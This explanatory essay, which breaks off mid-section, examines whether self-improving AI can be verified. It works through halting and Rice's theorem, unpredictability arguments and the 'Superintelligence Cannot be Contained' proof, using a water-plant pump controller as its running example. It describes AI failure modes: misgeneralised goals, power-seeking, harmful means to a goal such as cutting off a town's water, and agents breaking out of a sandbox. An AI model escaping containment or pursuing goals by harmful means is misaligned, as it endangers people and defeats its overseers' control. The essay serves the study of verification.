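# Verifying self-improving AI: is the limit on predicting behaviour or on recognising general intelligence?

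## What it means to verify an AI that rewrites itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a successor that is better at producing further successors. Verifying a program means establishing, by proof or testing, that it has a stated property. Many people who write about recursive self-improvement expect it to be hard to verify, and they give two main reasons, which often appear in the same paper and are easy to confuse.

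Suppose a program, A, controls the chlorine pumps at a water treatment plant. Every minute it reads the sensors and sets the dose. A is also allowed to modify its own code, and one night it writes a 40,000-line program, B, and proposes B as its replacement. An engineer has to decide by morning whether to run B.

She might want to know which dose B will return at noon tomorrow, or which dose it will return for every possible sensor reading. She might want to know whether B has a property the plant needs, such as never returning a dose above the legal limit. Or she might want to know whether B is more intelligent than A, and perhaps whether it has become generally intelligent, able to do much more than run pumps. If it has, she would presumably no longer want to treat it as a pump controller.

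These questions are separate, and answering one can leave the others open. Suppose that B can return a dose only through its last line, which compares the rest of the program's result with the legal limit and returns the smaller number. Then B never returns a dose above the limit. The engineer can be sure of this without knowing what B will return at noon or anything about how intelligent B is, though her certainty covers only the number B returns, not faults such as a stuck valve. She could also have a complete table of tomorrow's doses and still not know whether B is better than A at writing programs.

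Behaviour prediction is the ability to say in advance what a system will do, whether that means its exact actions, their outcome or how often something occurs. Answering the question about noon requires this ability. Recognition is the ability to determine whether a system is generally intelligent, or more intelligent than its predecessor. Answering the question about the legal limit does not obviously require either ability.

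### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Plenty of software changes itself, and most of it raises no great problem. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts such programs by how much the changes achieve. The lowest level is plain self-modification, which improves nothing. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but their underlying algorithm stays the same. The next level is ordinary self-improvement. A genetic algorithm, for instance, compares candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best on a fixed measure. The scores rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this non-recursive optimisation, because one component optimises a different one.

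A recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better", as Yampolskiy puts it. Repeated improvement alone is not enough. In his example, a program that makes other programs faster is applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the next by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain (the figures are illustrative). Adding hardware, such as more memory, doesn't make a system better at improving itself either, though designing a faster type of memory may. Recursive self-improvement could replace most of the code from one generation to the next, perhaps with an altogether different approach, so Yampolskiy suggests thinking of the system as creating a different system with the same goals. This matches the engineer's position, since B is a new program to her rather than a lightly edited version of A.

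Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* sets out a more formal definition by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. A goal is a function G that gives every output a numerical score. A program has the goal G if, from some point on, its score keeps rising as it gets more time, without ever falling or reaching a maximum. One program improves on another if both have the goal and, roughly, the new one scores higher. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving with respect to G if it starts an infinite sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program improves on the one before and, when given a special input, outputs the text of the next.

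This definition is weaker than "getting better at getting better", since it doesn't require the steps to grow. Even so, only a proof could confirm that a system meets it, because the claim covers infinitely many programs, each over an unlimited stretch of time, and testing covers a finite number of runs. The definition also relies heavily on G, which fixes in advance what "better" means. General intelligence has no such function, and Yampolskiy asks whether a new version that plays better chess but worse poker is an improvement.

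He also separates direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes itself, from an indirect kind, where it works with people or other AI systems. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. AI companies' work in late 2026 is closest to the indirect kind, because AI systems write much of the code and do a growing part of the research but still need people. According to Anthropic's own reporting, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and reviewing AI-written code had become a bottleneck.

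### Turing machines and the halting problem

Several of the best-known arguments about verifying AI rest on theorems from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. The theorems are not hard, but their exact wording matters.

Alan Turing introduced the Turing machine in a 1936 paper. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, most computer scientists accept that a machine this simple can compute anything computable.

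The model assumes that the tape never runs out and that a computation can take any length of time. If no Turing machine can do a job even with unlimited memory and time, no computer that anyone builds can do it either.

Turing also showed how to write any machine as a string of symbols, and he described a universal machine that reads such a string from its tape and imitates the machine it describes. A program can therefore be the input of another program. This is why A can write B, and why it makes sense to ask for a checking program that would take the text of B and return a verdict.

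The halting problem asks for a checker of a very modest sort. It would take the text of any program P, together with an input w, and tell us correctly whether P eventually stops when it runs on w or goes on forever. No such checker exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a popular proof, which goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is such a checker, and call it H.
2. Use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program P and asks H whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D halts.
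3. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have answered that it would not. If D loops, H must have answered that it would halt. Either way H got D wrong, and we assumed that H is never wrong.

So the halting problem is undecidable. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If P halts, we can find that out by running it, but if P is still running after a year, we don't know whether it will halt tomorrow.

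In principle, the answer is different for a real computer because its memory is finite. A deterministic machine with finitely many possible configurations must eventually either halt or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. One could therefore decide the question by running the machine until it does one or the other. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long, so this is impractical as a general method.

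### Rice's theorem

Halting is only one property we might want to know about a program. To see which other properties are also undecidable, we need to distinguish two kinds.

Here are two ways to double a whole number n. One program adds n to itself. Another starts from zero and adds 2, n times over. They return the same output for every input, so they share every semantic property, which is a property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Returns an even number whenever its input is a whole number" is a semantic property, and both programs have it. But the programs differ in length. Length is a syntactic property, one that concerns how a program is written, and two programs with identical input-output behaviour can differ on it. Some syntactic properties are trivial to check. To find out how long a program is, count the characters. (For large n the two programs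 also differ in running time. That is a fact about how a program runs and not about how it is written, but it is not semantic in the present sense either, because inputs and outputs do not settle it.)

Semantic properties are much harder to decide. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over the class of all programs, however simple or important the property is. Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs generate, but the theorem is now usually stated in terms of inputs and outputs.

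The proof is by reduction, showing that a checker for the property would give us a checker for halting. Suppose the property is doubling, and C is a checker that decides, for every program, whether it returns twice its input for every whole number. To decide whether a program P halts on an input w, we write the following program.

```
T(n):
    run P on w
    return n + n
```

If P halts on w, T gets past its first line and returns n + n for every n, so T doubles its input. If P does not halt on w, T never gets past its first line and returns nothing, so it does not double its input. We could therefore find out whether P halts on w by giving T's text to C, without running T. Since P and w are arbitrary, C would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so C cannot exist.

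The same argument works for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack, not just doubling. If a program stuck in an endless loop lacks the property, we replace the line that returns n + n with a program that has it. If the endless loop has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other.

Rice found that ruling out programs that fail to halt does not help. A variant of the construction shows why.

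```
U(n):
    run P on w for n steps
    if P has halted by then, return 7
    otherwise return 0
```

U halts on every whole number n, whatever P is, and it returns 7 for some n exactly when P halts on w. So no algorithm can decide, for every program that always halts, whether it ever returns 7. A guarantee that B always returns a dose would not give the engineer a general method for finding out whether any of the doses is too high.

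### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem is less of a problem for the engineer than it looks. It rules out one algorithm that gives the right answer for all programs, but somebody may still be able to prove something about a particular program. After stating the result in its strongest terms, Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Here is a particular program. Its input is a whole number n, zero or greater.

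```
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
return 0
```

The program halts on every input, because each pass through the loop lowers n by one and the loop stops when n reaches zero, after exactly n passes. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do, and it also shows that the output is always 0. We can prove both properties for this program even though no algorithm can decide either one for all programs.

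Undecidability applies to a question about a whole class of programs, not to a question about a single program. For any yes-or-no question about the single program B, either a checker that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. The engineer needs a proof about B to know which, and Rice's theorem does not rule one out.

People often mistake "no method works for all programs" for "no method works for this program". Yampolskiy describes the theorem as saying that, for an arbitrarily chosen program, "it is impossible to test if it has any non-trivial property". This is right if it means that no single test works for every program, but not if it means that we can choose a program and be sure that no test will work on it. He presumably means the former, because he goes on to say that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

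The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that an AI could not reliably work out from another AI's source code how it makes decisions, and could not do so even from its own code. One reply points to a program consisting only of "return 0", which plainly halts. Another objects that if the reasoning were sound, nobody could ever show anything about any program. I think this second objection refutes the post, though not every argument that starts from Rice's theorem.

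However, no formal proof system that proves only true statements can settle every question about what programs do. If such a system contained, for every program and input, either a proof that the program halts or a proof that it doesn't, we could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until we found the relevant one, which is impossible. So some programs run forever even though the system cannot prove that they do. A stronger system will settle some of these cases and leave others. Similarly, B could have the property the engineer cares about even though the system cannot prove it, in which case she would never find a proof.

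But she does not have to accept whatever A sends her. She can ask for a certificate, meaning a proof that B has the stated property, and reject B if none arrives. A simple procedure can check such a proof line by line, even when finding one is not mechanical. The programming language Coq handles halting in a similar way. Its rules allow only programs that halt, but they also exclude some programs that would have halted. An engineer who refuses every uncertified successor will likewise lose some good ones, which seems a reasonable trade for a water plant.

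### Two explanations, and a view on which neither ability is needed

One explanation for why a self-improving AI would be harder to verify than other software is that nobody can know in advance, even in principle, what a more intelligent system will do. Alfonseca and colleagues support this by using the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument from self-reference, that a system trying to simulate itself in full would need all its memory for the model and have none left to record the result. He writes, "An agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." If a system cannot foresee even its own behaviour, it seems unlikely to foresee that of a more intelligent successor, and its engineers seem even less likely to.

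The other explanation is that we cannot recognise when a system has become generally intelligent, or when a successor is more intelligent than the system that built it. Yampolskiy makes this case too. To choose the more intelligent of two candidate successors, a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem. On this explanation, the engineer's worry is that B may already be a system that needs special precautions, and that she cannot find this out by measuring it.

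These are not the positions of two opposed camps. Yampolskiy holds both, and so do Alfonseca and colleagues.

Another view is that someone with neither ability can still certify a successor. The line in B that caps the dose is a toy example. The most developed proposal of this kind is the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. An obvious worry is the amount of proving required, since, as Yampolskiy points out, a proof of safety applies to one particular text and every rewrite needs a new one. He suspects that slightly modified code will be easier to re-prove than new code. That may well be true, but by his own account a recursively self-improving system could replace most of its code from one generation to the next. He also suggests that some parts, such as the encoded goals or the module that does the verifying, might have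 to stay fixed. A proof that relied only on those parts would still hold after everything else was replaced.

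## The argument that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one

The idea that nobody can foresee what a more intelligent system will do began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell began his rejection letter, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines minds greater than our own has this problem, in a passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. (Arbital is a reference site on AI alignment to which Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed.)

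Vinge later applied this argument to history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought we would have to discard our models of the future once it did. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most diligent extrapolations ended in "the unknowable".

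He supported this only with an analogy, that the change would be as great as the one from the lower animals to us. He was also not entirely consistent, because in the same essay he guesses that a strongly superhuman mind would have many components, some of them very competent on their own, and that its world would still have work for machines of roughly human ability. In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) noted that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it happens depends on who is predicting. It would never happen for someone who found a way to make one meaningful prediction, however much everything else changed.

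### The proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes a narrower claim, about a single system rather than a whole era. It defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions an intelligent system will ...", even if we know its goals.

The thought behind his proof is easiest to see in chess. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, Arbital points out, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. Yampolskiy puts a superintelligence in Deep Blue's place and argues by contradiction:

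1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

If steps 2 and 3 are right, the conclusion follows, but "accurately" in step 1 has to mean "in every case". Suppose I match Deep Blue's choice on 39 moves out of 40 and leave my queen undefended on the other. I have predicted Deep Blue very well, but I will probably still lose, so my predictions don't show that I am as good as Deep Blue. The proof would therefore show only that every person gets at least one of the superintelligence's decisions wrong. It would not show how many they get wrong, or whether those are the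 ones that matter.

### More time, tools and copies

Step 2 assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be useful. In his essay, Vinge calls a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks as we do but much faster, perhaps a million times faster. What such a mind works out in one minute would take a person nearly two years. A prediction that arrives two years after the decision is ordinarily worthless, but the engineer at the water plant can leave the successor, B, switched off for as long as she likes while she works out what it would do with a given set of sensor readings.

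Whether she would then be as intelligent as B depends on whether speed is part of intelligence, but neither answer leads to a contradiction. If it is, she can predict B slowly without being its equal, and step 3 is false. If it isn't, B was never more intelligent than she is, and step 4 doesn't apply to B.

"Strong superhumanity" is more than speed, and Vinge doubts that extra time would close the gap. He imagines running a dog's mind very fast and asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, but people can follow written instructions and dogs can't. A program is a list of instructions. Someone with enough paper could carry them out one at a time, as a Turing machine does, and arrive at the program's output without understanding why it is a good one. This is hopeless in practice. If a chess program examines a billion positions before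 it moves, and a person needs a minute for each, a single move would take her about 1,900 years. It is still a counterexample to step 3, because she would reach the same decisions as the program without learning anything about chess.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "(without machine aid)". With machine aid, the prediction may be easy, because a second copy of a deterministic program returns the same move when given the same position and the same amount of search. A player who was sent those moves from the next room would play as well as the program, but this would be cheating rather than a sign of intelligence.

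So the proof uses a different predictor in step 3 than in step 4. Step 3 is plausible if the predictor is the person together with the copy, since the pair can do whatever the original can, but step 4 is about the person alone. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, but the definition doesn't make it smarter than a person who can consult another superintelligence.

Running a copy has drawbacks as a way of verifying a system. The copy needs the inputs that the original will get, and future inputs, such as tomorrow's sensor readings, aren't available yet. If the system acts on the world and the world reacts, the test has to simulate those reactions too. If the system is dangerous, running a copy of it is also dangerous. These are serious difficulties for the engineer, but none of them arises because she is less intelligent than B.

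### Every action and any property

Even if we grant the proof that nobody can predict every action of a superintelligence, does it follow that nobody can establish any property of those actions?

B's last line is a counterexample to this argument, because it caps the dose at the legal limit whatever dose the code above it proposes.

Applying the argument to properties of a move only partly repairs it. Suppose the legal moves in a chess position are numbered from 1 to 32. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them, starting with whether its number is above 16 and halving the range each time. If I could always answer all five correctly about Deep Blue's next move, I could predict the move, and I would be back in step 1. So I can't reliably answer all five, but the argument doesn't identify a particular one that I can't answer. It also doesn't rule out predicting a property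 that all the program's possible moves share, such as being legal.

Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He writes that "better-than-random statistical analysis" is still possible, though unpredictability limits how well it can do, particularly for superintelligent systems in novel domains. He also accepts that we can predict some things about the AIs we design, which is why he thinks it's worth trying to make them safer. Yet he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

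That conclusion also needs the premise that a system is fully safe only if someone can predict each of its actions. The capped dose is evidence against this premise, at least where "safe" means having one stated property. Yampolskiy (2020) himself says in *On Controllability of AI* that we can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that such a program is safe in every sense. If "100% safe" means having no harmful effects, the cap is not enough, and nobody has a complete list of the effects to exclude. But this difficulty comes from how much the word "safe" covers, and it would remain even if B were stupid.

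### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

In chess, a weaker player can often predict the result while being unable to predict the moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an advantage of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Someone who plays 100 games against an opponent rated 800 points higher should therefore expect to collect about one point. She can say so before the first game, though she can't name the moves that will beat her. The formula contains no information about moves at all.

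Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital calls our uncertainty about such a system Vingean uncertainty. As the system gets smarter, we become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of where they will lead. This is nearly the opposite of Vinge's view that smarter-than-human intelligence puts an opaque wall across the future.

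A forecast of a game's result is different from the sum of forecasts of its individual moves, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you put 5% on each. A second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. On any single turn you expect the same of both programs, but you expect very different games. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something better than the move you thought best, so you should lower your estimate of your own chances. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it has picked at random a move you had reason to think was bad, so you should raise your estimate.

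The two programs differ in how they choose moves. You know that Deep Blue searches for moves that lead to a win, and you can use that knowledge without doing the search yourself. A being with unlimited computing power wouldn't need it, because it could work out every line of play from the position on the board. Since our computing power is limited, we can know something about the consequences of an action that we can't work out from our beliefs about which action it will be.

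RandomBlue also counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that our surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between us and the system. Its moves are as hard to guess as Deep Blue's, but it plays badly. Similarly, Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI system that searches parts of a problem which people handle poorly might keep surprising us while being less competent than we are overall. Being unable to predict a system is therefore poor evidence that it is smarter than we are.

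The chess example has limits. The result is easy to predict only when one player is much stronger, and Deep Blue's advantage over Kasparov was small. It won by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the chronology in *Chess and Informatics*. That is 0.58 points per game, which corresponds to an Elo advantage of a little under 60 points, too small to predict any single game with confidence. The Elo formula also requires ratings from past games, and a successor that has not yet been run has none. Most importantly, the example relies on chess having a complete list of allowed moves and an agreed definition of winning.

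### When we cannot list the options

Outside board games there may be no such list. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. Within the game, a chess program is uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play, but the novice can be sure that it won't knock the board over.

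Even a superior intelligence can be contained in a small enough domain. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play the game perfectly too. The proof by contradiction doesn't apply there, since nobody can be better than perfect. But Yudkowsky adds that the computer playing the game is part of the real world. Its options would extend beyond the board if it could use its circuits as a radio and pay a bystander to punch the human player.

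Strong uncontainability, which is worse, arises when an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them in ways we wouldn't recognise as solutions. People in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces. But if they had been shown a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation and no chance to see it run, they would not have recognised it as a good idea. If a successor's knowledge exceeded the engineer's in the same way, reading its plans in advance might not help her much.

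Yampolskiy quotes replies to Vinge from Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who both thought we could still make some predictions about an agent like this. Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to say that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He argued that we can at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also thought that we might influence what superintelligent beings value, and that since they would be very good at getting what they value, we could predict a lot about how the world would end up from their values.

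These replies refute the claim that we can know nothing, since one successful prediction is enough to do that, but they are not equally useful to someone deciding whether to run a particular program. Physical limits are the most secure, although they depend on our having the physics right. They mostly rule out feats like faster-than-light travel, which no operator was worried about, and they don't rule out dangers like too much chlorine. The argument from economics applies only if there is competition. The argument from values could be the most informative, but it assumes that the creators manage to give the system the values they intended, which is a large part of what verification is supposed to establish.

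The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require knowing the system's values. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as energy. Arbital describes a hypothetical huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We can guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and therefore that somebody intelligent designed the machine, without knowing what the power is for. We may even be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its goals.

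Yampolskiy accepts this and goes further, writing that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. The alien machine example doesn't support so strong a claim. There we see the cables and infer their purpose, whereas to forecast what a system nobody has run will do, we have to reason from purpose to behaviour. Even if he is right, the engineer would know that B will try to get more electricity but not how, though she would have a reason to look at what B can do to the power supply.

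### Why knowing the goal may not be enough

In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to people who take comfort from the predictability of outcomes. They agree that nobody needs to predict a system's every output, since that would defeat the purpose of having the system. But they say we do need to know whether its behaviour tends to lead to acceptable outcomes, and they don't think we can infer this from its goal, because they don't think we know its goal. They consider three views of what a goal is.

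On one view, a system's goal is a summary of what it tends to do. For example, rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. We would then need to know how a system behaves before we could know its goal, so using the goal to predict the behaviour would be circular.

On another view, a system picks up its goal in training. Suppose we train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may learn to find the square or it may learn to prefer red floors, and its behaviour in the labyrinth looks the same either way. If it has learned to prefer red floors, it will start painting the ground as soon as it gets some red paint.

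Engineers might instead write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but they call it "a technological fantasy" for the trained systems that seem most likely to become generally intelligent.

The charge of circularity seems overstated. We can predict what a rabbit will eat tomorrow from what it has eaten before, and Elo ratings similarly predict future results from past ones. But we have no assurance that such predictions will hold when circumstances change. The case of the robot is harder to answer, and it shows why we can't apply the chess example to trained systems without further argument. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves because they had written the criterion themselves.

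Even if we know the system's goal, we may not know how it will reach it. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. If we know that B's goal is to keep the bacteria in the water below the legal limit, and that B is extremely good at this, we can predict the bacteria count with some confidence. But if B also controls the valves, it might keep the count down by cutting off water to half the town. This problem doesn't come up in chess, because any legal way of winning is acceptable.

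The number of bad paths is a poor guide to how likely a system is to take one, since an intelligent system doesn't choose its path at random. But a system whose goal concerns only bacteria has no reason to avoid the bad paths either. So someone who wants B to be safe has to put conditions on the means as well as the end, for example that B must never close certain valves. Such a condition covers all of B's actions, and showing that B meets it is again a different task from predicting which actions B will take.

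Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another argument that would rule out even a method tailored to one system. They claim that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it would have to go through the reasons first. They assume that a method for predicting safety would be simpler than the system it applies to, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the method on itself. It would then know the results of its deliberations about harmful actions without deliberating, which they claim is impossible, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

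The capped dose is also a problem for the claim about self-prediction. B could read its own last line and be certain, before deliberating, that the dose it returns will be within the limit, though it would still have to deliberate to find out the dose. So the claim is false if it means that a system can't know anything for certain about its result in advance. The weaker claim that it can't know the exact result is plausible, but a safety method doesn't have to supply the exact result. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum might answer that a useful safety property of a general intelligence will never be as simple as a cap on one number. They may be right, but that would be a claim about which properties we can prove, and the premise about deliberation doesn't establish it.

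They accept that their argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions. For example, one of them can predict with fair confidence that he won't have ice cream for dinner, without thinking about it in detail. But they argue that when human extinction is at stake, a probability is acceptable only with a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get one for the systems likely to become generally intelligent. I think this is their best point, and it doesn't depend on one mind being less intelligent than another.

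### What kind of prediction the argument excludes

The argument that Yampolskiy formalised rules out one kind of prediction. A person working unaided, with no more time than the system takes, can't correctly predict every action of a system that outperforms her, unless the domain is so simple that she already knows the best action. If B is better than the engineer at choosing doses, she can't use tomorrow's readings to predict every dose it will choose, though she probably wasn't planning to.

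Someone with a copy of the system, or enough time to carry out its instructions, can predict its behaviour exactly when the inputs are known. Predicting an outcome, or how often something will happen, doesn't require naming the actions, though it does require evidence about the system's goals or past behaviour. Nor does the argument rule out predicting a property that holds of every action the system could take. Showing that nobody can tell whether B will do harm, whatever time and equipment they have, would require an argument that doesn't depend on the predictor's intelligence.

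## The argument that harmful behaviour is undecidable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will harm people. The result holds however intelligent the checker is, and the programs in the proof need not be intelligent at all.

### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

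The argument uses a hypothetical function, Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and an input D representing the state of the world. It returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm, blocks R if the answer is "true" and lets R run otherwise. Since Control has to block exactly the harmful runs, anyone who had Control could use it to compute Harm.

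To show that nobody can have Harm, they write the following program.

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is any input for it, and HarmHumans() is a routine that harms people and then finishes. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets past its first line.

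Suppose someone has written Harm. Given the program HaltHarm and the input (T, I), Harm would return "true" exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The proof of Rice's theorem used the same construction, but with a line that doubles a number instead of one that harms people.

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that anything that solves the harming problem must simulate R in isolation from the world. That seems wrong, because the engineer at the water plant can read the last line of B, which caps the dose, and learn something about every run of B without simulating any of them. But the theorem doesn't depend on this claim, since it rules out every algorithm that always answers correctly, whether or not it simulates anything.

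As with halting, a long enough simulation can show that HaltHarm harms people on some input, but no simulation can show that it never will. Kang and Kim (2026) apply this to software security in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. One working attack proves that a program is unsafe, but no finite list of passed tests can prove that no attack exists, because that claim covers infinitely many cases. For example, OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents broke out of in July 2026.

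A more intelligent searcher doesn't remove the difficulty. Kang and Kim consider an AI model that suggests possible attacks, a checker that tries each one, and a budget after which the pair gives up and reports that the program is safe. They prove that this report will be wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. The proof assumes only that a computer can run the model and calculate the budget. A better model finds more of the existing attacks, but its failure to find one never proves that there are none. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends a similar limit to AI systems that check whether other programs carry out pre-defined harmful behaviour.

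### From all programs to a superintelligence

So far the theorem is about all programs, most of which are not superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is incomputable. They also apply Rice's theorem to the question of whether a machine is superintelligent.

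The assumption is weaker than the conclusion requires. Suppose B contains an interpreter that runs any program it receives, but the interpreter's output still has to pass through the line that caps the dose. B can now simulate any Turing machine, and the plant's pumps can certainly harm people. There may be no general way to tell which inputs will make B return a dose at all, but B still never returns a dose above the legal limit. The proof applies only if the result of an arbitrary computation determines whether the harmful operation runs, as it does in HaltHarm.

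HaltHarm is a single program, yet no algorithm can decide for every pair (T, I) whether it will do harm. The question can be undecidable only for a program that harms people on some inputs, because if a program harms nobody on any input, an algorithm that always answers "no harm" is right about it every time. An engineer who wants a program that is safe on every input should reject HaltHarm, and she can see why from its last line.

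### What the journal version changed

The paper first appeared as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), with the same theorem, proof and assumption about simulation. The preprint called containment impossible in principle, but the 2021 version narrows this conclusion to "total containment". It also adds a note that the halting theorem leaves it possible to predict that some programs will halt, though not to do this for every program.

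Their most important addition is that, because no exact algorithm can decide whether a machine is harmful, the best we can hope for is an approximate method with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

But a checker can err either by passing a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one. A checker that blocks everything never passes a harmful program. Neither does the engineer's rule of rejecting every uncertified program, provided the proofs are sound. The theorem implies that any checker that always answers will be wrong about some programs, but a checker can be built so that it errs only by blocking harmless ones.

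Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such a checker by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever it is harmless. Without that condition, an off switch would count as a solution. But a checker can be far more useful than an off switch without recognising every harmless program. The engineer needs only one that recognises enough of them to keep the plant running.

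### The reply about particular programs

Some of the extensive press coverage of the journal version presented it as a proof that AI safety is impossible. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge accept the theorem but deny that it has this consequence. They point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while developers want to know about the particular program they have written. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers routinely predict what their programs will do, and researchers have formally verified that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

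CSER recognises that the assumption about simulation is meant to block this reply. If a superintelligence might run any program as a subroutine, then verifying it would seem to require verifying every program. But developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want solved aren't arbitrary, and a system that ran programs at random would hardly be superintelligent.

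Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that people can carry out any program by hand, but they choose what to work on for reasons, and we don't regard them as unpredictable in principle. The example counts against the claim that universal machines are always unpredictable, but it offers less hope for certificates, since nobody has ever proved that a particular person will do no harm.

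Self-improvement complicates the reply, because A, rather than the engineer, wrote B, and A might write a program that nobody can analyse. The reply therefore depends on the engineer being able to reject any program that comes without a certificate, so that A has to look for programs it can prove things about.

It also does not change the practical problem. CSER says that complex programs can have unintended consequences that may be very hard to predict, and that this is a serious source of risk.

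### Whether verifiable programs are too limited

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, with applications such as train scheduling. But they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. We would want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a Turing-complete language, which can express any computable program.

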